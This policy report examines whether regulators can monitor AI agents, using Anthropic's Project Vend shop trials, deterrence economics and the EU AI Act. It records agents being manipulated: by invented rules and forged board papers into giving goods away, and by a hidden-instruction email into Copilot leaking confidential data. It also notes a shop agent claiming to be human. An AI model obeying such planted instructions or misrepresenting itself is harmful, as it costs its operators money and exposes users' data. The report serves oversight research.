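# Regulators' Capacity to Monitor AI Agents and Prevent Harm

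## What monitoring an AI agent involves and who is responsible for it

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent asked to book a holiday can search for flights, fill in the forms, pay and file the confirmation before its user has looked at any of it. Companies use agents to write software, run parts of their business and handle personal errands. Governments expect regulators to notice when agents cause harm and to stop it. Some legal scholars and policy researchers doubt that regulators can, given their limited staff and knowledge of the technology, and how little they see of agents in use.

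Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when its designers specify less of its behaviour, when it acts more directly on the world and when it can work towards a goal for longer. They do not count a language model alone as an agent. It becomes part of one when someone adds "scaffolding", the software that passes instructions to the model, stores its notes and connects it to tools such as a browser or a payment service. Different companies often supply the model, the scaffolding and the tools, which causes much of the difficulty in monitoring agents.

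### A shop run by an agent

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler. The agent was told in written instructions that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, message Andon Labs, keep notes, chat with customers on the workplace messaging service Slack, and change the checkout prices.

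The shop lost money. An employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, and colleagues then ordered other metal objects. The agent quoted prices without researching costs, bought a large number of cubes and put them on sale for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked it into offering discount codes. When one of them questioned the sense of giving Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of customers, the agent announced a plan to drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Each step was an ordinary use of a tool the agent was allowed to use, and someone checking single messages for forbidden content would have found little to object to.

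A second phase went better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a "CEO" agent to supervise it. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. But the CEO agent's oversight was questionable, since it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

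Anthropic then lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern, the columnist who looked after the machine and whose account To Vima republished, opened its Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them told the agent that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, and must stop charging. The agent set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which went to staff for free. By then the shop had lost more than $1,000. After a week Anthropic brought in the newer model and the CEO agent. Another journalist produced forged board papers suspending the CEO agent's authority, and the goods were free again.

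*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens its analysis of the European Union's AI Act with these trials. It attributes the $1,000 loss to the improved system, whereas Stern's account attributes it to the older model. This correction makes the improved system look only slightly better, because the forged papers defeated it too.

### The traces an agent leaves, and who holds them

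The AI Act divides responsibility along a chain. A model provider develops the general-purpose model, a system provider builds a product on it, and a deployer uses that product in its own work. In the newsroom trial, Anthropic was the model provider and the newspaper was the deployer. Andon Labs, which built and connected the hardware and software, comes closest to the system provider. Slack and the shops that sold the goods supplied tools and services. The table traces the free PlayStation and the other items through this chain, using Chan and colleagues' general rules for who can see what.

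| Step | Trace | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop opens | Written instructions, model version, list of tools | System provider, model provider |
| A journalist cites an invented rule | Message with name and time | Slack, deployer, agent log |
| The model produces a reply and an action | Reasoning text, call to the checkout tool | System provider; model provider while it keeps the data |
| Prices drop to zero | Entry in the checkout system | Whoever runs the checkout |
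| The agent arranges a purchase | Order and receipt | Seller, system provider |
| Goods leave the shelf | Camera footage, stock count | Deployer |
| The newspaper prints the story | Article | Anyone, including a regulator |

The most useful record is the agent log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says a full log contains the instructions, the users' messages, any outside material the model read, its reasoning text, its actions, the scaffolding records, and the times and identifiers that link these together. The company that runs the agent can see all of this if it stores it. A tool supplier sees only the requests that reach its own service. Some evidence is not in the log. The newsroom machine had no sensors or door locks, so the only records of what physically left it were the footage from a camera Stern had bolted on top and the stock list she kept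 by hand.

Model providers also keep logs for only a limited time. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. An investigator who hears of a harm after six weeks may therefore find that the model provider no longer has its copy of the logs.

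Nothing in the table would reach a regulator before it appeared in the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) records the episode as an incident because the agent's pricing and sales decisions led directly to a financial loss. The monitor draws on news articles, as Ezell and colleagues point out, and has no logs, system details or information about tools. The episode reached the monitor because Anthropic had invited journalists into the shop. A business that lost the same sum in private would have had little reason to tell anyone.

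The same gap appears in a case with higher stakes. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues tried to work out from the public notices why the assistant had complied. They could identify the likely kinds of cause, but they would have needed the log, the model's reasoning text and the documentation of Microsoft's defences to choose between them.

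### Who monitors, and what monitoring can stop

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US government report (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), defines monitoring as any measurement, tracking or information-gathering once a system is at least partly in operation. Companies do most of it. They run automatic filters and read their own logs to keep a product working and secure, and they can pause an agent immediately. Public authorities usually monitor indirectly. They read the documents that providers file, receive incident reports and complaints, and sometimes open investigations, so much of what they examine is the company's own monitoring. Practitioners at the report's workshops repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring, and the report lists this as an open question.

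Giving authorities a live feed of everything agents do would solve the problem of access but intrude on users' privacy. Chan and colleagues observe that when agents act for people in most of their affairs, information about the agents is close to information about the people. They recommend giving authorities more access for riskier activities, but only as much as an investigation needs.

Detecting harm and preventing it require different arrangements. Real-time monitoring, as Chan and colleagues describe it, examines an agent's actions as they happen and can block them, without necessarily storing any data. It works for rules that can be written in advance, such as a spending cap or a ban on selling below cost. Logs are used afterwards to trace what went wrong and who was responsible. In the second phase of the shop trial, the two agents were ready to sign a contract for onions to be delivered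 in January at a fixed price, until a member of staff told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. A real-time filter would have caught this only if its author had thought to include a rule covering onions. An agent that screens job applicants may discriminate in a way that no single decision reveals, and this could be detected only by keeping records over months and comparing them across employers.

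Emergency stops are not a complete solution either. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a kill-switch works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it, and that a system can be rolled back only if it has a safe earlier state to return to, which is not the case after an irreversible action. In any case, regulators rarely get the chance to halt an agent mid-action. They prevent harm by requiring safeguards before a product reaches the market, ordering it off the market after the first damage, and making companies expect a penalty.

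### The public bodies

Several public bodies come up repeatedly in the debate. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and supports national authorities. The decision that created it, on EUR-Lex, also tasks it with developing ways to test these models. National market surveillance authorities in EU countries check products after they reach the market, including AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests models and writes guidance but does not regulate. The US government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, as reported in FedScoop's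 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Sector regulators oversee one field, such as finance, medicines or road safety, whatever technology a firm uses in it, but an agent's actions can span several fields. The shop agent nearly traded in onion futures, and it also offered a staff member $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to act as its security guard. Its conduct came close to concerning both a financial regulator and a labour inspectorate, but neither would have had reason to look at a snack business.

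### The claim and its three parts

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that constraints on institutional capacity "undermine the ability to effectively monitor the actions of AI agents" and to prevent the resulting harm. Institutional capacity means what an authority can do in practice, rather than what the law allows it to do. The claim covers three distinct shortages.

Resources are staff, money and computing power. Expertise is relative, and the company that built an agent knows more about it than the official who has to judge it. Visibility, as Chan and colleagues define it, is information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Noam Kolt stresses the lack of visibility in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He argues that people outside the leading companies know little about how those companies design and test their agents, and that agents work at a speed and scale that make traditional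 monitoring ineffective.

Suppose a wholesaler complains to an authority about an order from a shop like Anthropic's. If the authority lacks resources, the complaint waits in a queue. If it lacks expertise, an official obtains the agent's log but cannot tell whether the instructions, the model or a forged document caused the problem. If it lacks visibility, nobody at the authority knows that an agent placed the order or which company holds the log. A larger budget shortens the queue. It helps with expertise only to the extent that public salaries can attract people whom AI companies also want to hire, and it does little for visibility unless someone is required to keep records and hand them over.

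Gardhouse and colleagues base their case on the text of the AI Act and on published figures for staff and pay. This evidence shows what regulators have to work with, but not how many more harms a better-equipped authority would catch.

### Four explanations of weak oversight

Authorities may see and stop so little because they lack capacity, but they may also lack legal authority, and some of the evidence in *Regulating AI Agents* fits that explanation just as well. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the companies that supply an agent's tools mostly fall outside the Act's categories, and that the Act relies largely on reports made before a product reaches the market. More staff would not change either fact. The difference between capacity and legal authority is clearer outside the EU. The British institute has more than 150 staff but no law to implement, according to an opinion piece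 in European Business Review. In the United States, the framework for testing the most advanced models is voluntary and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had not published it by September 2026. Guidance from October 2026 covers incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, mainly during training and testing. It asks companies to share reports with CAISSI, but they may decline, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

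A government may also not want much oversight. *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a November 2026 Associated Press report published in Spanish by El Comercio, found that CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its evaluations. The government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people told the AP that closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more money and standing, but critics feared that officials would soften or suppress its findings. A small budget suggests a shortage of capacity, but it is also a political choice, so low spending doesn't show whether a government lacks capacity or will. Barring staff from publishing their findings, or never using existing powers,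 would point to a lack of will.

The remaining possibility is that nobody yet knows how to monitor agents well. Rao and colleagues describe best practices and validated methods as "nascent", and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for telling when an agent had created other agents to do part of its work. In the office shop trial, for example, over two days in the spring of 2025, the agent sent messages describing itself as a person, promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and repeatedly tried to email Anthropic's security team. Anthropic had built the model and helped to run the trial, but could not explain what had caused this.

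These explanations can all be true, but they predict different outcomes. If methods are missing, companies will overlook or fail to explain harms caused by their own agents, however many engineers they employ. If authorities lack capacity or legal powers, companies will know of harms that regulators do not. In that case, comparing authorities that work under the same law but have different numbers of staff would help show whether capacity or legal powers matter more.

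## Economic theory: how much a regulator can deter with few inspections

A regulator can deter violations that it would never have detected. Many drivers keep to the speed limit on roads where police have never stopped them, because they know it could happen. Since the 1960s, economists have worked out how likely and how severe punishment has to be before people obey, and their formulas show how much a small regulator can deter with few inspections.

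### The deterrence formula

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, counts the essay among the first to apply economics to crime and law enforcement. Becker meant it to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and other white-collar offences, so it extends easily to companies. For a company that weighs only its average gains and losses, breaking a rule does not pay when

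p × F > g

Here p is the chance that the authority detects and punishes the violation, F is the fine, and g is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a company saves €1 million by leaving a safeguard out of its agent, and the authority catches one such company in 1,000. To deter the company, the fine has to exceed €1 billion. Under a cap of 3% of annual turnover, such as the AI Act's for providers of general-purpose models, the authority could impose that fine only on a company with a turnover above about €33 billion. A company with a turnover of €500 million would face at most €15 million, so the authority would have to catch more than one violator in 15 to deter it.

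The best argument against worrying about small staffs comes from the same formula. Because it multiplies p by F, an authority that halves its inspections can restore the deterrent by doubling the fine. Inspections use up public money, whereas a fine moves money from the company to the state, and Becker puts its cost to society at about zero. He concludes that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to bring the chance of detection close to zero and raise the fine until it deters enough of them. He does not aim to stop every violation, because beyond some point catching one more offender costs more than the harm it prevents. Undetected violations therefore do not prove on their own that a regulator has too few people.

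Becker observes that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but punished them severely, and he suggests that they did this to save money on policing. A legislature that writes large fines into an AI law but funds only a few inspectors may have the same motive.

### Where large fines stop working

Becker's conclusion depends on how offenders feel about risk. People who enjoy a gamble respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, so for them a rare, enormous fine is a poor substitute for inspectors. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. The crimes included burglary and robbery, so the studies are weak evidence about companies. He also notes that judges and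 juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. An official may hesitate for the same reason to fine a company €1 billion for a violation that saved it €1 million.

Insolvency sets a harder limit on penalties. If the company in the example is a start-up with €2 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so raising the legal maximum fine would not help deter it. To deter it, the authority would have to catch more than half of all such violators.

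Fines also come after the harm. The formula describes companies that estimate p and F correctly, and some will misjudge them and go ahead. A company can refund an overcharged customer, but if its agent has published thousands of medical files, no payment makes them private again. Only a check before release or a block on the action itself would have helped.

Finally, a fine can influence only a company's decisions, and a company doesn't decide to commit a violation it doesn't know about. The onion contract in Anthropic's shop trial nearly became such a violation. The threat of a fine might have led Anthropic to check its agents' contracts more carefully, or to check them less, since a log that reveals a violation to the company is also evidence against it. A company that fears a ruinous fine has a reason to keep fewer logs, unless the law punishes missing logs about as heavily as the violations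 they would have shown.

### How many logs 36 people can read

The chance of detection depends partly on how much an authority can read. A hypothetical authority with 36 staff, each working 1,600 hours a year and taking 30 minutes to read one agent log, could read 115,200 logs a year if the staff did nothing else. If the agents it oversees produced 10 million logs a day, or 3.65 billion a year, the staff would read about one log in 32,000.

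An automatic filter for suspicious logs that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones would still produce about 3.65 million false alarms a year, some 32 times what the staff can read. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.003% for 36 people to review every alarm.

The filter is still worth having. If it flags every harmful log and staff read a random selection of the flagged logs, the chance that they read a given harmful log rises from 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 32. The table shows the results of the deterrence formula at both chances for a company that gains €1 million from a single violation, assuming that staff recognise the violation when they read the log.

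| How the authority finds the violation | Chance of detection | Fine needed | Turnover at which a 3% cap allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker example above | 1 in 1,000 | €1 billion | €33 billion |
| Staff read logs at random | 1 in 32,000 | €32 billion | €1.1 trillion |
| Staff read a random share of the filter's alarms | 1 in 32 | €32 million | €1.1 billion |

With the filter, the same 36 people could deter many companies that random reading would not. A real filter would miss some harmful logs, and if it missed half, the fine in the last row would double. The greater danger is a kind of violation that the filter always misses, because a company that knew this could commit the violation without risk.

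The table also treats each violation as an isolated event that leaves a trace in one log, but a company that routinely breaks a rule leaves traces in many. If a violation appears in 100,000 logs a year, random reading has a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, compared with about 3% if it appears in 1,000. A small staff reading at random can therefore deter routine violations, as long as a reader can recognise the violation in a single log. Officials who read logs one at a time would miss discrimination that shows only across many decisions, no matter how many officials there were.

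Theory does not give the real value of p, the share of all violations that an authority finds. The authority cannot calculate it from its case files either, because they contain only the violations it found. Reading logs at random is a weak deterrent against rare violations, but it helps to estimate the total. If the 36 staff read 115,200 randomly chosen logs and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one log in 38,000 contains a recognisable violation. There could still be up to about 95,000 such logs a year. Reading times and companies' gains from violations are just as uncertain. Half an hour per log is an assumption, and the log of an agent that worked for two days could take far longer. Often only the company knows how much it gains by leaving out a safeguard.

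### Patrols and alarms

Reading logs at random is an example of what the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called a "police patrol" in a 1984 paper on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. On a patrol, the overseer examines a sample of activity on its own initiative, to find violations and to discourage them by its presence. With a "fire alarm", the overseer sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it acts when somebody complains. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of an alarm is the 2014 scandal in which news reports and an inspector general revealed that veterans had died while on waiting lists for hospital care, and Congress investigated and passed a law. The manual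 adds that its lessons generally apply to overseeing private companies.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms because interest groups bear the cost of monitoring and legislators spend their time on the problems that voters care about (summarised in Magazinnik's 2020 MIT lecture, *The Bureaucracy*). Alarms should suit an understaffed AI regulator for the same reasons. If examining a complaint takes 20 hours, the 36 staff in the example could handle 2,880 a year, and each would concern a harm that someone thought worth reporting.

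But an alarm sounds only if someone notices the harm and connects it with an agent. A business whose agent deletes its customer database notices within hours, knows the cause and probably has the log, but it may prefer to keep quiet. A job applicant whom an agent rejects usually doesn't know that an agent was involved, and never sees the other applications that would show a pattern. The victims of a flaw like the one in Microsoft's office assistant might not learn that anyone had taken their data. If the agents that set prices for competing shops all stopped undercutting one another, customers would pay a little more and have no reason to suspect it.

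People who do notice may not want to complain. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) discusses work by the economist Canice Prendergast on officials who hand out benefits. Clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but stay silent when the official wrongly grants one. Similarly, in the newsroom trial, the only people outside the companies who saw the agent fail were the journalists who took home free goods. They had nothing to complain about as customers, and reported the failure because it made a good story.

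Alarms can also ring too often. Cameron and Gordon describe research on appeal courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling. If the judge dissents over trifles, the Supreme Court learns to ignore the dissents. In their own model of elections, a challenger's accusation against the politician in office informs voters only if they can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the politician calls it fake and many voters disregard it. A complaint about an agent has the same weakness when the company denies it and nobody has kept the log. A rule that made companies store logs and show them to an authority after a complaint would therefore help alarms more than patrols, because officials would need to read only the few logs that settle a dispute.

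### What the company knows and the regulator does not

Reading capacity would matter less if companies told regulators what they knew. In 1982 the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson analysed why a company might not, using a model in which a regulator sets the terms for a monopoly without knowing its costs. Suppose that each unit costs the company either €6 or €10 to make, and that the regulator wants 100 units. If the regulator pays whatever cost the company reports, a company with costs of €6 will report €10 and make a profit of €400. If the regulator offers only €6, a company with costs of €10 will close.

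The regulator can make lying less profitable by paying €10 per unit to a company that reports high costs but buying only 40 units from it. A low-cost company that lies then earns €160, so the regulator can get it to report truthfully by letting it earn the same profit on the full 100 units. The regulator still does worse than if it knew the company's costs, because it pays €160 more to a low-cost company and buys 60 fewer units for the public from a high-cost one.

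An AI regulator meets this problem when a provider objects that storing every agent log for a year would be ruinously expensive. If officials exempt every provider that makes this objection, all of them will make it, but if officials grant no exemptions, some useful products may disappear. Baron and Myerson's reasoning suggests making the exemption less attractive, for instance by granting it only to providers that keep their agents out of high-risk work. Providers that could store the logs cheaply would then have less reason to ask for it.

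Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the analysis in 1986 to a regulator that can see a company's final costs but not how hard the company tried to reduce them. Safety reports raise the same difficulty. A provider that reports few incidents may have built a careful agent, given it easy tasks or not looked hard for incidents. An authority that rewards low numbers may therefore encourage providers to look less.

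Scholars have long disputed how badly all this weakens an overseer. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps in the study of legislatures and government agencies. One holds that experts will use their knowledge to mislead the politicians who rely on them, so delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The other believes that oversight is enough to prevent this. For AI agents, the answer probably depends on whether the regulator has any source of information that the company does not control. Even occasional independent tests make false reports riskier, just as occasional inspections deter violations.

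Private information also gives companies a motive to influence the officials who might uncover it. Laffont and Tirole developed this idea into a theory of capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. In the example above, the company loses its €160 if an official discovers and reports that its costs are low, so it would pay up to €160 for the official's silence. A company with more at stake could afford to pay more. The payment could be a bribe or the prospect of a well-paid job later.

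Dependence on industry expertise can produce a similar result without any payment. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) point out in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* that US agencies often lack money for AI specialists and lose candidates to companies that pay more, while trade secrecy keeps much of the important information inside those companies. Agencies invite comments on draft rules partly to draw on outside expertise, including the industry's. If the only people who can explain an agent's log work for the company that built the agent, officials will tend to learn the company's explanation. Sharma and Rozenshtein also describe a more direct method, in which lobbyists persuade Congress to limit what an agency may do.

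Hiring experts does not make an authority neutral either. Magazinnik's lecture covers a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in which a government that cannot match private salaries has to attract experts by offering them discretion over policy. The people who accept have strong views about what the policy should be. An AI regulator staffed this way might resist the industry quite well, but companies could fairly object that its staff had settled on their views before they joined.

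### When lawsuits do better than inspectors

If inspecting is expensive and regulators can be captured, a government could rely more on courts to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses restaurant sprinklers to explain why this can be cheaper. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and lowers the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of damage, and checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. With a fine of $100,000, an authority has to inspect 2% of restaurants to make sprinklers worth installing, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant. A court checks only after a fire, which happens at 1% of restaurants once they have sprinklers, so the average cost is $5 per restaurant.

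The court can check less often than an inspector because the restaurant's choice affects the chance of a check. An owner who skips the sprinklers raises that chance from 1% to 4% and faces an expected bill of $4,000, twice the price of the system. An inspector does not visit more often when a restaurant skips a precaution, unless the inspector has some other sign of it.

The advantage disappears when victims cannot trace the harm. If fewer than half of the victims in this example managed to sue, the owner would expect to pay less than $2,000 in damages and would save money by skipping the sprinklers. Many of the harms that agents cause are easier to overlook than a restaurant fire.

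An earlier paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984), sets out four considerations that determine the choice between liability and regulation. Liability does better when companies know more about the risks than the regulator does, when they can pay for the harm they cause, when victims are likely to sue, and when it costs less to administer than regulation.

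Differences in knowledge favour liability over regulation for AI agents, because a provider usually understands its own system better than any official does and can choose the cheapest safeguard. But this advantage is smaller than it looks, since Anthropic could not explain some of its own shop agent's behaviour, and a small business that deploys an agent may know less about it than the regulator does.

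The largest providers could compensate the victims of most accidents, but a start-up that builds an agent on someone else's model might go bankrupt after one. A government can require such companies to carry insurance. *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* uses an economic model of environmental accidents to compare a regulator that firms can capture with compulsory insurance and liability for a firm's financiers. Either approach can be better, depending on factors such as the cost of prevention and how much it lowers the risk of an accident, so the danger of capture alone doesn't rule out regulation.

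The biggest weakness of relying on lawsuits to deter harm from AI agents seems to be that victims may not sue. A victim has to notice the harm, discover that an agent caused it, and work out whether to sue the model provider, the company that built the product or the one that used it. By then, the model provider may have deleted its logs. Sharma and Rozenshtein add that plaintiffs in the United States must show a concrete injury, which is difficult when a harm is indirect or spread over many people. Regulatory agencies can act on a risk before it has harmed anyone in particular.

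Administrative costs depend on how the damage is distributed. Liability leads to court costs only after something goes wrong, so it is economical for rare and serious accidents. If an agent overcharges a million customers by €5 each, hardly anyone will sue, and a single authority can recover the money far more cheaply than a million claimants could.

Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, while activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation as well. By his four tests, the courts can mostly handle an agent that wipes out one company's database, because the victim knows what happened, has lost enough to sue and can often produce the log. A regulator is needed when an agent leaks the data of thousands of people or quietly turns down applicants of one ethnic group, but a small regulator that waits for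 complaints is most likely to miss cases of this kind.

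## Legal analysis: what the law lets regulators see, and when

The EU AI Act requires companies to send regulators documents before a powerful model or a high-risk system goes on sale, and to report serious incidents afterwards. Regulators can also demand more information, so they do not have to wait for complaints. How much they learn about agents this way depends on what the documents contain and when they arrive.

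In a hypothetical case, a start-up builds an agent that sorts job applications. The agent runs on a general-purpose model from a large American company and uses a third company's background-check service. It goes on sale in January 2028, and by that summer it is rejecting older applicants more often than younger ones with the same qualifications. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so its strictest rules apply.

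### What reaches the regulator

The table sets out the main information channels that Gardhouse and colleagues identify in the Act, starting with those that operate before release.

| Information | Sender and recipient | When | What it reveals about the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model in training | Model provider to AI Office | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold | That a powerful model is on its way |
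| Safety framework | Model provider to AI Office, under a code of practice | Within five business days of the provider confirming it | General plans for tests and safeguards |
| Model report | Model provider to AI Office, under the same code | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Test results for one version of the model |
| Registration | System provider to an EU database | Before sale | The provider's name and the intended purpose |
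| Serious-incident report | System provider to a national authority or the AI Office; model provider to the AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A harmful event that the provider has linked to its product |
| Complaint | Anyone to a national authority; a company building on a model to the AI Office | At any time | Whatever the complainant noticed |
| Whistleblower's report | Employee or contractor to an authority | At any time | What people inside the company know |
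| Scientific Panel alert | Independent experts to AI Office | When they suspect a risk at EU level | A wider pattern, if the experts can find one |

The threshold for systemic risk depends mainly on the computing power used in training, so the notice concerns the size of the model and may arrive years before anyone builds the recruitment agent. The code of practice is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign. Signatories have to test their models with tools and scaffolding attached, so a model report can contain useful findings about how a model behaves as an agent, but it cannot cover a product built after the tests. The start-up's registration names the agent and its purpose but does not show whether the agent treats people fairly.

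Once the agent is in use, the authorities depend on someone noticing the problem. The Act makes this slightly more likely by requiring employers to tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision, and to explain its role to those who ask. Applicants still cannot see how the system treated anyone else, but the start-up's engineers can, and EU law protects them if they report what they find.

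The logs would be the best evidence. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but they do not have to send them to an authority unless it asks.

### The power to ask

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains three powers the AI Office has had over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. One of them, under Article 91 of the Act, lets the Office demand technical documentation, model reports and other material it needs to check compliance.

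Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give access through a programming interface or to the source code. The office must first consult a board of national representatives, and can evaluate a model when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.

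Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds documents or refuses access, so hiding evidence does not lower the maximum fine. But the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and a provider that did not look for a problem will argue that it did neither.

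An evaluation under Article 92 might show that the American company's model tends to mark down older applicants, but it would not show what the start-up's agent had done to real ones. An authority needs powers over the finished system to find that out.

### Who supervises which agent after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The amendment makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that belong to very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems built by model developers, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products such as medical devices. They also supervise most deployers and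 systems built on an unrelated company's model.

In the recruitment case, the AI Office supervises the American company as a model provider, while national authorities supervise the start-up and the employers. If the American company had built the same recruitment agent itself, the AI Office would supervise the agent too, and national authorities would supervise only the employers, though applicants would notice no difference.

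The AI Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, with a court's permission where national law requires it. They can order a company to explain its system and preserve data, and impose daily penalties until it complies. They can also make a company that has broken the rules pay for the investigation, which relieves the AI Office's small budget in cases it wins.

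The power to order companies to preserve data may matter most for agents. A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office sends the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, while Anthropic, by default, kept its logs for 30 days in 2025. Unless officials order the company at the start to preserve its data, it could delete its copy of a log before they decide whether to open a case.

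The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so registration and incident reporting for these systems are in effect postponed too.

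According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system launched before the high-risk rules take effect comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If the start-up had launched its agent two months earlier, in November 2027, it could have sold the same product without registering it. Companies often give an agent new tools or a newer model, and they will probably dispute which of these changes are significant.

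### Testing the case against the Act

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this system tells regulators too little about what agents do after release. Most reports come before release, and later updates are periodic. Providers report an incident only if they can link it to their product, which is hard when several companies have contributed. Tool suppliers fall outside the Act's main categories.

The point about timing is correct for information that regulators receive without asking. No channel in the table gives a regulator a routine account of what an agent did last month. Providers must monitor their products after release, but most of the results stay with the company. The Commission must issue guidance by September 2027 on how providers should plan this monitoring for high-risk systems. The argument is weaker where regulators can demand information. A national authority could obtain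 the recruitment agent's documentation and datasets, inspect the start-up without notice and, under certain conditions, read the source code. However, it would struggle to know that this agent, out of thousands, was worth investigating.

A signatory of the code must revise its model report when it has reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold, and at least every six months for its most capable models. But the start-up can connect its agent to a new tool in an afternoon without telling the model provider, which would then have no reason to revise the report.

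The Act is stricter about incident reports than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once a causal link to the system is reasonably likely, and the definition of a serious incident includes harm to which a system led indirectly. The start-up must therefore report if it considers it likely that its agent caused the discrimination, even if it can't prove this. But the start-up could blame the model, the model provider could blame the start-up's instructions, and both could suspect the background-check service. If each sincerely thinks that the fault lies elsewhere, nobody files a report. The Act also requires a provider that reports an incident to investigate it, but the provider of a high-risk system, unlike a model provider, has no specific duty to send the authority the results.

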